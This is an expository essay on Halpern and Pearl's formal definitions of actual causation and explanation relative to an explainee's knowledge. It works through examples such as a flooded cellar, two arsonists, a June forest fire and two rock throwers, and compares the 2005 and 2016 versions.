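# Halpern and Pearl's causal account of explanation, and how it is fitted to the person who asks

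## Causal models, actual causes and the person who asks why

Halpern and Pearl's account of explanation formally defines what counts as an answer to the question "why?". Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, computer scientists at Cornell University and the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted a definition that machines could use in planning, diagnosis and language, and that could also handle the examples philosophers had collected against earlier accounts. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) start from a person (the explainee) who asks why a certain fact (the explanandum) holds. They hold that a good answer must tell the explainee something new, and that the explainee must be able to see that the answer, if true, would be a cause of the explanandum, or very probably be one. They do not require the answer to be true, but note that this requirement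 is easy to add.

Halpern and Pearl's account combines two older ideas. The first is that to explain an event is to say something about its causes. The second, which they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is that an explanation depends on what the person who asks already knows. Gärdenfors's own account uses probabilities.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Most modern discussion of explanation starts from Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which uses neither idea. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument whose premises must be true and must entail the explanandum. At least one of the premises the argument needs must be a law of nature.

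We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. The length is the height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the derivation seems a good explanation of the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same law. This argument meets Hempel's conditions just as well, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of why the pole is ten metres tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis, which is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

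Statistics do not supply the missing direction of explanation either. Salmon had earlier proposed that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. But a long shadow raises the probability of a tall pole, just as a tall pole raises the probability of a long shadow. Adding a third variable may not help because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one factor with two separate effects can produce the same pattern of dependence as a chain in which the first event causes the second and the second causes the third. Some philosophers still hope to recover that direction from inference alone. Halpern and Pearl instead start from causal relations. In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) criticizes Hempel's account for neglecting both causality and what the explainee knows.

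### A flooded cellar

The tool for the causal half is the structural model: a set of variables, with an equation for each one whose value the model determines. Suppose that a tenant's cellar floods if a water pipe bursts or if the nearby river comes over its bank. Three variables, each 0 or 1, describe this: Pipe (1 if the pipe bursts), River (1 if the river overflows) and Cellar (1 if the cellar floods). These are the inside variables, or "endogenous" ones in Halpern and Pearl's vocabulary. An outside ("exogenous") variable U stands for the weather, which the model takes as given. It has the form (i, j), where i is 1 if the frost is hard enough to split the pipe and j is 1 if the rain is heavy enough to raise the river. The equations are:

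- Pipe = i
- River = j
- Cellar = max(Pipe, River)

A setting is one assignment of values to the outside variables, so this model has four: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). No variable in the model depends on itself, even indirectly, so each setting determines the values of all the other variables. We can work out Pipe and River first, then Cellar. A primitive event is a statement that one variable has a particular value, such as Pipe = 1. A conjunction, such as Pipe = 1 ∧ River = 1, joins several primitive events with "and".

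Halpern and Pearl (2005), in the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language. The difference from ordinary algebra shows when someone intervenes, that is, fixes a variable from outside and overrides its equation. If a caretaker insulates the pipe so well that no frost can split it, Pipe = 0 replaces Pipe = i and the other two equations stay as they were. This intervention is written [Pipe ← 0]. In the setting (1,1), the statement [Pipe ← 0](Cellar = 1) is true because the river still gets in. Intervening on an effect does not change its causes, so pumping the cellar dry, [Cellar ← 0], does not mend the pipe or lower the river. Likewise, a taller flagpole has a longer shadow, but shortening the shadow with a wall does not shorten the pole.

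Halpern and Pearl define causes using a model that already has causal equations in it. They argue that this is not circular because the equations express general causal knowledge, such as that burst pipes flood cellars, while the definition uses that knowledge to find what caused one particular flood. They do not aim to reduce causation to something else.

A more serious worry is how much depends on the modeller. Only inside variables can be causes, so if the model has no variable for the blocked drain, the drain cannot count as a cause of the flood or explain it to anyone. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a virtue, since it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model is better. They concede that they have no general theory of how to choose a model.

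### When two causes each suffice

By the traditional test for a cause, familiar from Hume and the law courts, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the setting (1,1), the night brings both frost and heavy rain, so the pipe bursts and the river overflows. Either event alone would have flooded the cellar, so neither is a cause of the flood by this test.

Halpern and Pearl repair the test by applying it while holding other variables fixed, if necessary at values they did not actually have. With River held at 0, the cellar floods if the pipe bursts and stays dry if it does not, which reveals the dependence that the river had masked. The hard part is deciding which variables may be held fixed, and at what values, because without restrictions far too many things would count as causes.

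Their 2005 definition answers this in its second condition. Let M be a model, u a setting and φ the explanandum. X = x is a conjunction of primitive events (X may stand for several variables at once), and the sign ⊨ means that what follows it is true in the model and setting before it. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the effect really happened.
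- **AC2.** One can divide the inside variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. With W held at w′, changing X makes φ false.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W₀ ← w′, Z₀ ← z*]φ for every subset W₀ of W and every subset Z₀ of Z, where z* are the values the Z variables actually had. With X at its actual value, φ stays true however much of W one moves to w′, and however much of Z one puts back to what it was.
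- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of the conjunction satisfies AC1 and AC2.

To test whether Pipe = 1 is an actual cause of the flood on the night of frost and rain, we put River in W with w′ = 0 and leave Pipe and Cellar in Z. Clause (a) holds because the cellar is dry when Pipe and River are both 0. Clause (b) holds because the cellar floods when Pipe is 1, whether River is set to 0 or left at 1. So the burst pipe is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the river.

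Clause (b) matters in a slightly larger model, where the house has a main tap and a burst pipe leaks only while the tap is open, so that Cellar = max(min(Tap, Pipe), River). Suppose that one night the tap is open, the pipe is sound and the river overflows. The open tap contributes nothing to the flood. But if Pipe is set to 1 and River to 0, the cellar floods with the tap open and stays dry with it shut, which is all that clause (a) requires. Clause (b) rules out the tap as a cause because it requires the cellar to flood even when only River is set to 0, and with the pipe still sound, the cellar is then dry although the tap is open. The first version of the definition, from 2001, required (b) only for the whole of W at once, so the open tap would have counted as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, recounts how Hopkins and Pearl exposed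 this flaw with a similar example about a loaded gun.

Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter because it lets one hold variables only at their actual values. On the night of frost and rain, this rules out holding River at 0, so the cause is the conjunction Pipe = 1 ∧ River = 1, and each event is only part of the cause.

AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary events. If the hall clock happened to stop that night, "the pipe burst and the clock stopped" would satisfy AC1 and AC2 but fail AC3, because the clock is not needed. Halpern and Pearl call a conjunction that satisfies AC1 and AC2 a sufficient cause, whether or not it satisfies AC3, so adding true events to an actual cause always gives a sufficient cause. The name can mislead, because a sufficient cause need not bring about the effect in every setting, only in the one at hand and under the variations in AC2. Their definition of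 explanation uses sufficient causes.

AC3 does not always reduce a cause to a single event, though Halpern and Pearl also believed that it did. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gave a counterexample. A and B both vote for a candidate, who wins if A votes for her or if two scanners both record B's vote. If A did not vote for the candidate, A would blank the scanners. The two scanner readings together are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause alone, because the candidate loses if A's vote is removed and only one reading is restored. Such cases are rare, and the causes in the standard examples from philosophy and law are single events.

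A deeper objection in the same paper is that equations alone cannot determine what caused what. Suppose an assassin has a change of heart and does not poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let one variable be 1 if the assassin holds back, another be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and a third be 1 if the victim survives. The third variable is the maximum of the other two, the same equation as in the cellar example, and those two are again both 1. Under AC1 to AC3, the antidote is therefore a cause of the survival, just as the burst pipe is a cause of the flood, but most people would deny that the antidote was a cause.

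Halpern and Pearl had let modellers exclude far-fetched combinations of values. Halpern argues that no fixed list of exclusions is adequate, because what is far-fetched depends on what actually happened. He ranks states of the world by how normal they are and allows the test to use only those at least as normal as the actual one. If a poisoned coffee with no antidote counts as less normal than what took place, the antidote is no longer a cause. The drawback is that the model now needs a normality ranking as well as a set of equations.

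### What the explainee considers possible

So far, all the facts were known, and the only question was which of them were causes. The person who asks why rarely knows all the facts. Halpern and Pearl represent what a person knows by an epistemic state, K, which in the simplest case is the set of settings that the person considers possible. A person knows something when it is true in every one of those settings. In Halpern's example, someone who knows that it is sunny in Ithaca, but not whether it is sunny in Berkeley, considers two possibilities: sun in both towns, or sun in Ithaca and rain in Berkeley.

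Suppose the tenant is abroad and does not know what the weather has been at home. K then contains all four settings. A neighbour calls to say that the cellar has flooded. This rules out (0,0), the only setting in which the cellar stays dry, and leaves (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in K. The tenant now knows that Cellar = 1, which holds in all three settings, but not that Pipe = 1, which holds in only two. If asked why the cellar flooded, the neighbour can say "the pipe burst". The tenant did not know this, and the burst pipe is a cause of the flood in both settings where it occurs. A plumber who has already seen the split pipe has a smaller K, containing only (1,0) and (1,1), and learns nothing from the same answer. Only information about the river could be new to the plumber.

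Halpern and Pearl turn this into a definition with four conditions. Under this definition, an explanation is a conjunction that the explainee does not yet know and that would be a sufficient cause in every setting in K where it is true. The same event can therefore explain the flood to the tenant but not to the plumber, even if the model stays the same. When the explainee is unsure how things work (the tenant may never have heard that the river can reach the house), K contains pairs of a model and a setting, and the explanation may have to include part of the model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still starts from K as a set of settings within a fixed model and makes what counts as an explanation depend on what the agent knows.

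Halpern and Pearl call a setting a "context", so in the cellar model the frost and the rain are the context. Designers of systems that explain themselves to users use the word differently. In *SmartEx*, a framework for smart homes and offices, Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024) treat contexts as pairs of an attribute and a value, such as a user's role and "guest", or a user's state and "meeting". It is safer to call the first a "setting" and the second a "contextual factor".

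Sadeghi and colleagues adopt Halpern and Pearl's conjunction of primitive events, which they grant is a simple and general way to compose an explanation. But they object that it leaves out the user and the user's circumstances, and so yields a mechanistic explanation that "may not address the user's needs". This objection overlooks part of the 2005 definition. K belongs to the explainee, so the tenant and the plumber already get different answers. But K contains only what a person considers possible. It doesn't cover the tenant being in a meeting with time for only one sentence, or the landlord preferring that strangers not be told about the pipes.

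## Two arsonists and an explanation that needs both

Halpern and Pearl place four conditions on an explanation, and each of them refers to K, the set of settings that the explainee considers possible. Suppose that the explainee knows the right model M and is unsure only about the setting. A conjunction X = x is then an explanation of the explanandum φ relative to K if:

- **EX1.** (M, u) ⊨ φ for every u in K. The explainee knows that the explanandum is true. Someone who asks why the forest burned down takes it as settled that it did.
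- **EX2.** X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) for every u in K such that (M, u) ⊨ X = x. In every setting where the explanation is true, it is a cause. The explainee does not know which setting is the real one, so the answer has to work in all of them.
- **EX3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of the conjunction satisfies EX2. This keeps out unnecessary detail.
- **EX4.** (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) for some u in K, and (M, u′) ⊨ X = x for some u′ in K. The explainee neither knows the explanation already nor has ruled it out. Without the part about u′, a conjunction that is false throughout K would satisfy EX2 trivially, because there would be no setting in which to test it.

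These are the conditions of 2005. Halpern revised them in 2016, adding one about interventions.

People often say "Aha! That explains it" just after they learn a fact, which may seem to conflict with EX4. Halpern and Pearl reply that the fact explains the event relative to what the person knew before learning it.

### Two forest fires with the same causes

Halpern and Pearl's main example is a dry forest in which two arsonists drop lit matches in different places. They consider two versions. In the either-match fire, one match is enough to burn the whole forest down. In the two-match fire, a single match would die out, and it takes both to burn the forest. Let Match1 and Match2 be 1 if the arsonists drop their matches, and Fire be 1 if the forest burns down. The versions differ in one equation:

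- Either-match fire: Fire = max(Match1, Match2)
- Two-match fire: Fire = min(Match1, Match2)

When both arsonists drop their matches, each match is an actual cause of the fire in both versions, as Halpern and Pearl show in the first part of their paper. The either-match fire has the same structure as the cellar on the night of frost and rain, so the same argument works. The two-match fire is simpler, because the forest would have survived if only one match had been dropped.

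A list of causes therefore does not distinguish the two fires. But learning only that arsonist 1 had dropped a match would be enough to tell a detective why the forest burned in the either-match fire. In the two-match fire, it would, in Halpern and Pearl's words, "only beg another 'How come?' question", because the detective would now want to find the accomplice.

### Testing the answers

To see how the four conditions capture this difference, we need a K with some uncertainty in it. Let Lightning be a third inside variable, and suppose that lightning alone can always burn the forest. The equation for the two-match fire becomes Fire = max(min(Match1, Match2), Lightning). We can write a setting as three digits, for arsonist 1, arsonist 2 and lightning. If the detective knows only that the forest burned, K contains five settings:

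| Setting | What happened | "Arsonist 1 did it" | "Arsonist 2 did it" | "Both did it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | Lightning only | False | False | False |
| (1,0,1) | Match 1 and lightning | True, but not a cause | False | False |
| (0,1,1) | Match 2 and lightning | False | True, but not a cause | False |
| (1,1,0) | Both matches | Cause | Cause | Sufficient cause |
| (1,1,1) | Both matches and lightning | Cause | Cause | Sufficient cause |

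EX1 holds because the forest burns in all five settings. "Arsonist 1 did it" (that is, dropped a match) satisfies EX4, since it is true in three settings and false in two. It fails EX2 because of the setting (1,0,1), where the match went out and lightning burned the forest. To make the fire depend on the match, we would have to suppose both that lightning did not strike and that arsonist 2 dropped a match. But clause (b) of AC2 requires the forest to burn even if we take away only the lightning, and it would not. The match is in the same position as the open tap in the house where the pipe was sound. "Arsonist 2 did it" fails in the same way in (0,1,1).

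"Both did it" is true in two settings and is a sufficient cause in each, so EX2 holds. We can check this in (1,1,1) by supposing that lightning did not strike. The forest then burns with the two matches and survives without them. EX3 holds because neither half of the conjunction satisfies EX2 alone, and EX4 holds because the conjunction is false in three settings. Halpern and Pearl reach the same result with a smaller K, in which one or both arsonists dropped matches.

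Lightning is also an explanation here. It is a cause of the fire in all four settings in which it strikes, and K also contains one setting with a fire but no lightning. The four conditions do not determine which explanation is better, so Halpern and Pearl add probabilities over K to compare them.

In the either-match fire, Fire = max(Match1, Match2, Lightning), and K contains every setting except (0,0,0). "Arsonist 1 did it" is true in four of these seven settings. It is a cause in all four, because if we hold the other match and the lightning at 0, the forest burns only if arsonist 1 drops a match. So either arsonist alone explains the fire. "Both did it" satisfies EX1, EX2 and EX4 but fails EX3, because one arsonist would be enough.

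The right answer also changes as the detective learns more, because the definition leaves out what the detective already knows. Suppose that arsonist 1 has confessed to dropping a match in the two-match fire. This leaves (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) in K. "Arsonist 2 did it" is now true only where both matches fell, and it is a cause in both of those settings, so it is an explanation by itself. "Both did it" now fails EX3.

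### Why the explanation can be longer than the cause

In the two-match fire, the conjunction of both matches is an explanation but is not an actual cause in any setting. In (1,1,0), each match is an actual cause by itself, so the conjunction violates AC3. This is why EX2 requires only a sufficient cause, which may contain more than it needs. If EX2 required an actual cause, the detective would have no explanation that mentioned the arsonists, because each match alone would fail in one of the settings with lightning and the conjunction would fail in every setting.

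AC3 and EX3 both remove unnecessary events, but AC3 applies to one setting and EX3 applies to the whole of K. An event that is enough in one setting may contribute nothing in another, so an explanation that has to work in every setting in K may need more events.

Under Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, an actual cause, unlike an explanation, is always a single event. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved this theorem, which they restate in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2002), and Mark Hopkins proved it independently. Halpern and Pearl believed that causes are always single events, but the two vote scanners are a counterexample under the 2005 definition. Halpern proved that a cause under that definition is still a single event whenever the variables in the proposed cause depend on no inside variables other than each other. This result applies to the forest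 fire, because the matches and the lightning depend only on the setting.

Losing the general theorem made causes harder to compute. If causes are always single events, a program doesn't need to check AC3. Under the 2005 definition, it must verify that no smaller part of a proposed cause meets the other conditions. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues show in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that this check puts the problem in a higher complexity class.

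### "And he sneezed"

Suppose that arsonist 1 also sneezed in the forest. "Arsonist 1 dropped a match and sneezed" satisfies EX2, because it is still a sufficient cause of the either-match fire wherever it is true. But it fails EX3, because the match alone satisfies EX2. In the two-match fire, EX3 likewise reduces "both dropped matches and arsonist 1 sneezed" to "both dropped matches".

EX3 tests whether a shorter conjunction would satisfy EX2, not whether each event contributed to the fire. An explanation can therefore include an event that did not contribute, if that event carries information about the others. Suppose the detective in the two-match fire knows that arsonist 1 is allergic to arsonist 2's dog, and would have sneezed only if arsonist 2 was there dropping a match. The detective can then infer the second match from the sneeze, so "Arsonist 1 dropped a match and sneezed" is true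 only in settings where both matches fell. This conjunction satisfies EX2 and neither of its halves does, so it meets all four conditions even though the sneeze did not help cause the fire.

### When there is nothing left to explain

If lightning is impossible and only the two arsonists could have started the fire, the two-match fire has no explanation. The detective knows that the forest burned and that this takes two matches, so K contains only the setting in which both arsonists dropped a match. With only one setting in K, the detective already knows or has ruled out every statement, so none can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl comment that no explanation is necessary in this case.

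The either-match fire is different even without lightning, because K contains three settings: arsonist 1 alone, arsonist 2 alone, and both. Eiter and Lukasiewicz find that each arsonist is an explanation, but the two together again fail the minimality condition.

The verdict on the two-match fire depends on treating the detective as a perfect reasoner. K contains only settings compatible with everything the detective knows, so the detective counts as knowing whatever follows from that knowledge. A real detective might know that the fire took two matches and that there were only two possible arsonists, without having concluded that both did it. Telling the detective so would be useful, but it would not be an explanation under the definition.

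### April rain and a fire in June

The answer to a why-question also depends on exactly what the person is asking about. Halpern and Pearl show this with a story from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. It rained heavily in April, there were electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning set the forest on fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. By the traditional test, the rain seems to have caused the June fire, which would not have happened without it. In a passage that Halpern and Pearl quote, Bennett denies that delaying a fire, whether by a month or a minute, counts as causing it.

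Halpern and Pearl use one variable for the April rain, one for the months with storms, and one for the fire, which can be absent, in May or in June. They do not write out the equation for the fire, but their verdicts require the following:

| | Storm in May only | Storm in June only | Storms in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry April | May fire | June fire | May fire |
| Wet April | Fire | June fire | June fire |

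If the explanandum is a fire in May or June, the April rain is not a cause, because changing the rain never changes whether the forest burns. If the explanandum is a fire in June, the rain is a cause, because with storms in both months, a dry April would have brought the fire forward to May. The storms are a cause in both cases, because there is no fire without them.

An explainee might know that there was a fire and at least one storm, but not when the storms came or whether April was wet. K then contains six settings, one for each cell of the table. Each of the three storm patterns explains the fire, but neither a wet April nor a dry April does, since neither is a cause of it in any setting.

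If the same person learns that the fire was in June and asks why, K must shrink. Halpern and Pearl let it contain three settings: a wet April with a storm in June only, a wet April with storms in both months, and a dry April with a storm in June only. The rain is now an explanation, as is each of the two storm patterns. If the person already knows about the rain and both storms, K has one member, and neither the fire nor its date has an explanation.

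Two of these verdicts depend on debatable choices. The first choice is in the cell for a wet April and a storm only in May, where Halpern and Pearl need the forest to burn. One could equally suppose that the wet forest would survive that storm. A dry April would then be an explanation of the fire, because with a storm only in May, the forest would burn only if April was dry.

The other is the claim that rain explains the June fire. In the setting with a storm in June only, the fire would have happened in June whether or not it had rained. The rain counts as a cause there only because AC2 allows us to suppose a May storm that did not happen. Halpern's 2015 modification does not allow this, so under it the rain would not be a cause in that setting, and EX2 would fail. Halpern and Pearl allow for such changes, since the rest of their definition of explanation can be used with a different definition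 of cause.

### An explanation need not be true

"There was a storm in June only" and "there were storms in both months" both explain the June fire relative to the same K, although they cannot both be true. This can happen because EX1 to EX4 refer only to what the explainee considers possible, not to what actually happened, so in effect they define a candidate explanation.

We usually expect an explanation to be true as well. Halpern and Pearl show that one can add this requirement by defining explanation relative to the pair (K, u*), where u* is the actual setting, and requiring that (M, u*) ⊨ X = x. One can also require u* to be in K, so that the explainee never rules out the actual setting. K then represents knowledge, not just beliefs that may be mistaken. Halpern and Pearl leave both requirements out of the basic definition because they make no significant difference to the examples.

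### "One or the other did it"

Under the 2005 definition, an explanation can join events with "and" but not with "or". Halpern and Pearl had already ruled out disjunctions as causes, arguing that once we know all the facts, "A or B caused the fire" can only mean that A caused it or that B did. They admit that this argument is weaker for explanations, where the facts are not all known, since we can sensibly say that one of the arsonists did it without knowing which.

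Halpern and Pearl give two reasons for banning disjunctions. First, EX4 would allow some disjunctions and reject others in a way they find artificial. Suppose that the possible causes of the two-match fire are the two arsonists together, lightning and an unattended campfire, and that K contains settings for each. "It was the arsonists, lightning or a campfire" is true throughout K, so it fails EX4, but "it was the arsonists or lightning" passes. With ten possible causes, a disjunction of nine would pass and only the disjunction of all ten would fail. Second, they could see no reasonable way to restate the minimality condition for disjunctions. Removing an event makes a conjunction weaker but a disjunction stronger.

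The argument from EX4 proves less than it seems to. EX4 requires only that an explanation be new, and ruling out one possible cause in ten does give the explainee some new information, though not much. EX4 also accepts a single event that is false in just one far-fetched setting. It does not measure how informative an explanation is, which is a problem for explanations with and without "or".

When a disjunction seems the natural answer, Halpern and Pearl recommend changing the model. In the either-match fire, one can replace Match1 and Match2 with a single variable, Arson, which is 1 if at least one arsonist drops a match. "There was an arsonist" then becomes the primitive event Arson = 1. If lightning is also possible, this event satisfies all four conditions.

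The remedy works well for this case. Halpern and Pearl's example model can no longer identify the culprit, but a modeller can easily fix this by keeping Match1 and Match2 and making Arson depend on them. The model can then support either answer, depending on how much detail is available. It is harder to decide which disjunctions deserve a variable. Ten possible causes can form 1,013 disjunctions, and a modeller who added a variable for the disjunction of nine of them would bring back the explanation that Halpern and Pearl called artificial. The remedy therefore depends on the modeller recognising that "an arsonist" is a sensible category and that "an arsonist or lightning" is not.

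It also assumes that disjunctions matter only when someone is ignorant of the facts, which Günther disputes in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*. He takes up a case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. A train is heading towards a person tied to the track. Between them, the track splits into two branches that rejoin, and the right-hand branch is broken. One person, Flipper, switches the train to the left-hand branch. Another, Reconnecter, repairs the right-hand branch in time for the train to have used it. The train goes left and kills the person on the track. That person would still have died if only one of the two had acted, but would have lived if neither had. Sartorio concludes that neither act caused the death, and that the cause was that at least one of the two people acted.

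Here we know all the facts, and the cause still seems to be a disjunction. Adding a variable for "at least one of them acted" would give Sartorio the cause she wants. But as long as the two separate acts stay in the model, each of them also satisfies AC1 to AC3 and so counts as a cause, which she denies. Günther therefore changes the theory to count "if Flipper or Reconnecter acts, the person dies" as true when the person dies under each of three interventions: both act, only Flipper acts, and only Reconnecter acts. He then refines the definition of cause to admit disjunctions of this kind.

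This does not settle the matter, because Sartorio's case has the same equation as the either-match fire. In both, the outcome is the maximum of two variables that both equal 1. In the fire, though, it seems reasonable to call each match a cause. As with the antidote in the coffee, a definition that uses only the equations cannot match both intuitions.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Rafael Pass lift the ban on disjunctive causes altogether. Roughly, they call A a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. But they have to restrict which disjunctions can serve as C, because otherwise every true statement becomes a cause. If arsonist 1 sneezed, for example, C could be "arsonist 1 sneezed or the forest did not burn". If he had not sneezed and C were still true, the forest would not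 have burned, so the sneeze would count as a cause of the fire.

Halpern and Pass also restate minimality to cover disjunctions, requiring that no logically weaker statement meet the other conditions. This solves the technical problem from 2005, but it favours vague answers. If "one of the arsonists did it" meets the other conditions, then "arsonist 1 did it" is no longer minimal, even though a detective would much rather have the name.

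## A shattered bottle and the revised definition

Halpern and Pass use the revised definition of explanation that Halpern published in *Actual Causality* (2016) instead of the four conditions of 2005, and they combine it with his stricter 2015 definition of cause. Under the revised definition, an explanation may consist of things the explainee already knows, but it must also pass a test by intervention.

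### The rock that arrives second

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if Suzy had not thrown hers.

If a model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, it has the same equation as the either-match fire, and nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle:

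- SuzyHits = SuzyThrows
- BillyHits = 1 if BillyThrows = 1 and SuzyHits = 0, and otherwise 0
- Shatters = max(SuzyHits, BillyHits)

The 2015 definition keeps AC1 and AC3 and replaces AC2 with a single clause:

- **AC2 (modified).** There is a set W of inside variables, with actual values w*, and there are values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ.

Under the revised definition, changing X must make φ false, but we may hold some other variables at their actual values while changing it. The old clause (b) is no longer needed, because if X also keeps its actual value, nothing has changed and φ is still true.

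BillyHits was actually 0. With it held at 0, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she does not, so her throw is a cause. The same argument for Billy would require holding SuzyHits at 0, but it was actually 1.

*Causality Without Causal Models* uses the example of a loan to defend holding variables at their actual values, which may look like a trick designed for this case. A person's gender may affect a lender's decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. If we hold the lender's view of reliability at its actual value, we see only the effect that passes through salary.

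The stricter definition has a drawback when both causes really are sufficient. If both arsonists drop a match in the either-match fire, the cause is the conjunction of the two matches, as it was with the burst pipe and the river, and each match is only "part of a cause". In *Actual Causality*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, Halpern concedes that this seems to conflict with ordinary usage and suggests two ways to read it. Perhaps what we ordinarily call a cause is part of a cause in the formal sense. Or perhaps the real cause is the disjunction "at least one of them dropped a match", without which there would have been no fire. The second reading is close to Sartorio's view of the train.

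Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier definitions. The modified definition may therefore combine several of those causes into one conjunction, as with the two matches, but it never adds an event that was not a cause by itself under the earlier definitions.

### The revised conditions

In the 2016 version, a conjunction X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

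- **EX1(a).** For every u in K such that (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, at least one primitive event in X = x is a cause of φ in (M, u) or part of one.
- **EX1(b).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every u in K. Making the conjunction true by intervention brings about the explanandum everywhere in K.
- **EX2.** X is minimal: no smaller part of the conjunction satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- **EX3.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ for some u in K. The explainee considers it possible that the explanation and the explanandum are both true.

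The explanation is nontrivial if it also satisfies:

- **EX4.** (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) ∧ φ for some u in K. Knowing that φ is true does not already tell the explainee that X = x is.

EX1(b), the sufficiency condition, has no counterpart in the 2005 definition, where a "sufficient cause" had to work only in the settings where it was already true. Halpern's book uses the term in a much stronger sense, which requires the cause to bring about the effect in every setting of the model, as Borner (2023) explains in *Causal Explanations*. To distinguish the two, *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) renames the 2005 notion a "weak actual cause".

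EX1(b) falls between the two because it covers every setting in K and no others. An explanation can therefore leave out what the explainee knows. Suppose that a wet forest burns only if lightning strikes and someone drops a match, and that the explainee knows about the lightning. The match alone then satisfies EX1(b), but the explanation is trivial because anyone who knows that the forest burned can infer that someone dropped a match.

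The 2016 version also drops the requirement that φ be true throughout K, so K can describe what someone considered possible before learning that the forest had burned or the bottle had shattered.

### One throw or both

Halpern and Pass apply these conditions to three people who ask why the bottle shattered. The two rocks may now arrive in either order or together, and one hit is always enough to shatter the bottle.

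| | What the explainee considers possible | Explanation in terms of throws |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first; both threw and Billy's arrived first; only Suzy threw | Both throws |
| K₂ | Both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first; both threw and Billy's arrived first | Both throws, but trivially |
| K₃ | Neither threw; only Suzy threw; only Billy threw; both threw and the rocks arrived together | Either throw alone |

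In K₁, each throw satisfies EX1(b), because the bottle shatters in all three settings and an extra throw cannot prevent this. But neither throw alone satisfies EX1(a), because it is not even part of a cause in the setting where the other person's rock arrived first. The conjunction of both throws satisfies EX1(a), because one of the throws is a cause in each setting where both threw. The conjunction is also nontrivial, because the explainee considers it possible that only Suzy threw.

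The second person already knows that both threw and is unsure only about the order. The same conjunction satisfies EX1 to EX3 but fails EX4. Under the 2005 definition, it would not be an explanation.

In K₃, the rocks never arrive one after the other. Suzy's throw would shatter the bottle in all four settings, so it satisfies EX1(b). If both threw, her throw is not a cause by itself, but it is part of the conjunction that is, which is all EX1(a) requires. Billy's throw satisfies both conditions for the same reasons, so the conjunction of both throws now fails EX2. Since neither throw could have been idle in K₃, the explanation includes only one of them, whereas it includes both when either might have been idle.

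### Causes and explanations of different lengths

EX1(a) and EX1(b) can require different events. In the two-match fire, suppose K contains all four combinations of each match being dropped or not, including those with no fire. Forcing arsonist 1 to drop a match does not burn the forest if arsonist 2 stays at home, so EX1(b) requires both matches. But the conjunction of both matches is not a cause in any setting, so the fire would have no explanation if EX1(a) required the whole conjunction to be a cause.

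The reverse holds for the either-match fire. With the same K, either match alone is an explanation, but when both fall, only the two together are a cause. EX1(a) has to cover both fires, so it requires only that the explanation share an event with some cause.

Borner objects that this is too loose. In K₁, someone who hears that both children threw still cannot tell whose rock broke the bottle. One of the two throws also did nothing, and a causal explanation should not contain causally irrelevant events. Borner proposes instead that a potential explanation need only be the cause, in a stricter sense than AC1 to AC3, in some setting the explainee considers possible. Each throw is then a potential explanation by itself.

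The objection is right about the idle throw. But the 2016 definition also allows better answers for the explainee. "Suzy's rock hit the bottle" and "Billy's rock hit the bottle" each satisfy every condition relative to K₁, and either would settle who was responsible. However, the conditions give no reason to prefer these answers to "both threw".

### The June fire again

The 2005 and 2016 versions disagree about the fire in June. The explainee knows that the forest burned in June and considers three settings possible: a wet April with a storm in June only, a wet April with storms in both months, and a dry April with a storm in June only. If we use the 2016 version with the modified definition of cause, the verdicts are:

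| Proposed explanation | 2005 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in June only | Yes | Yes |
| Storms in both months | Yes | No, fails EX1(b) |
| Wet April | Yes | No, fails EX1(a) |
| Wet April and storms in both months | No, not minimal | Yes |

"Storms in both months" passes under the 2005 definition because it is true in only one of the three settings and is a cause there. EX1(b) requires testing it in the other two as well. In the setting with a dry April, adding a storm in May would have burned the forest in May, so the intervention does not bring about a June fire. This result holds under either definition of cause.

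"Wet April" fails because, under the modified definition, the rain is not a cause when the only storm was in June. Neither half of the conjunction passes alone, so the conjunction is now minimal.

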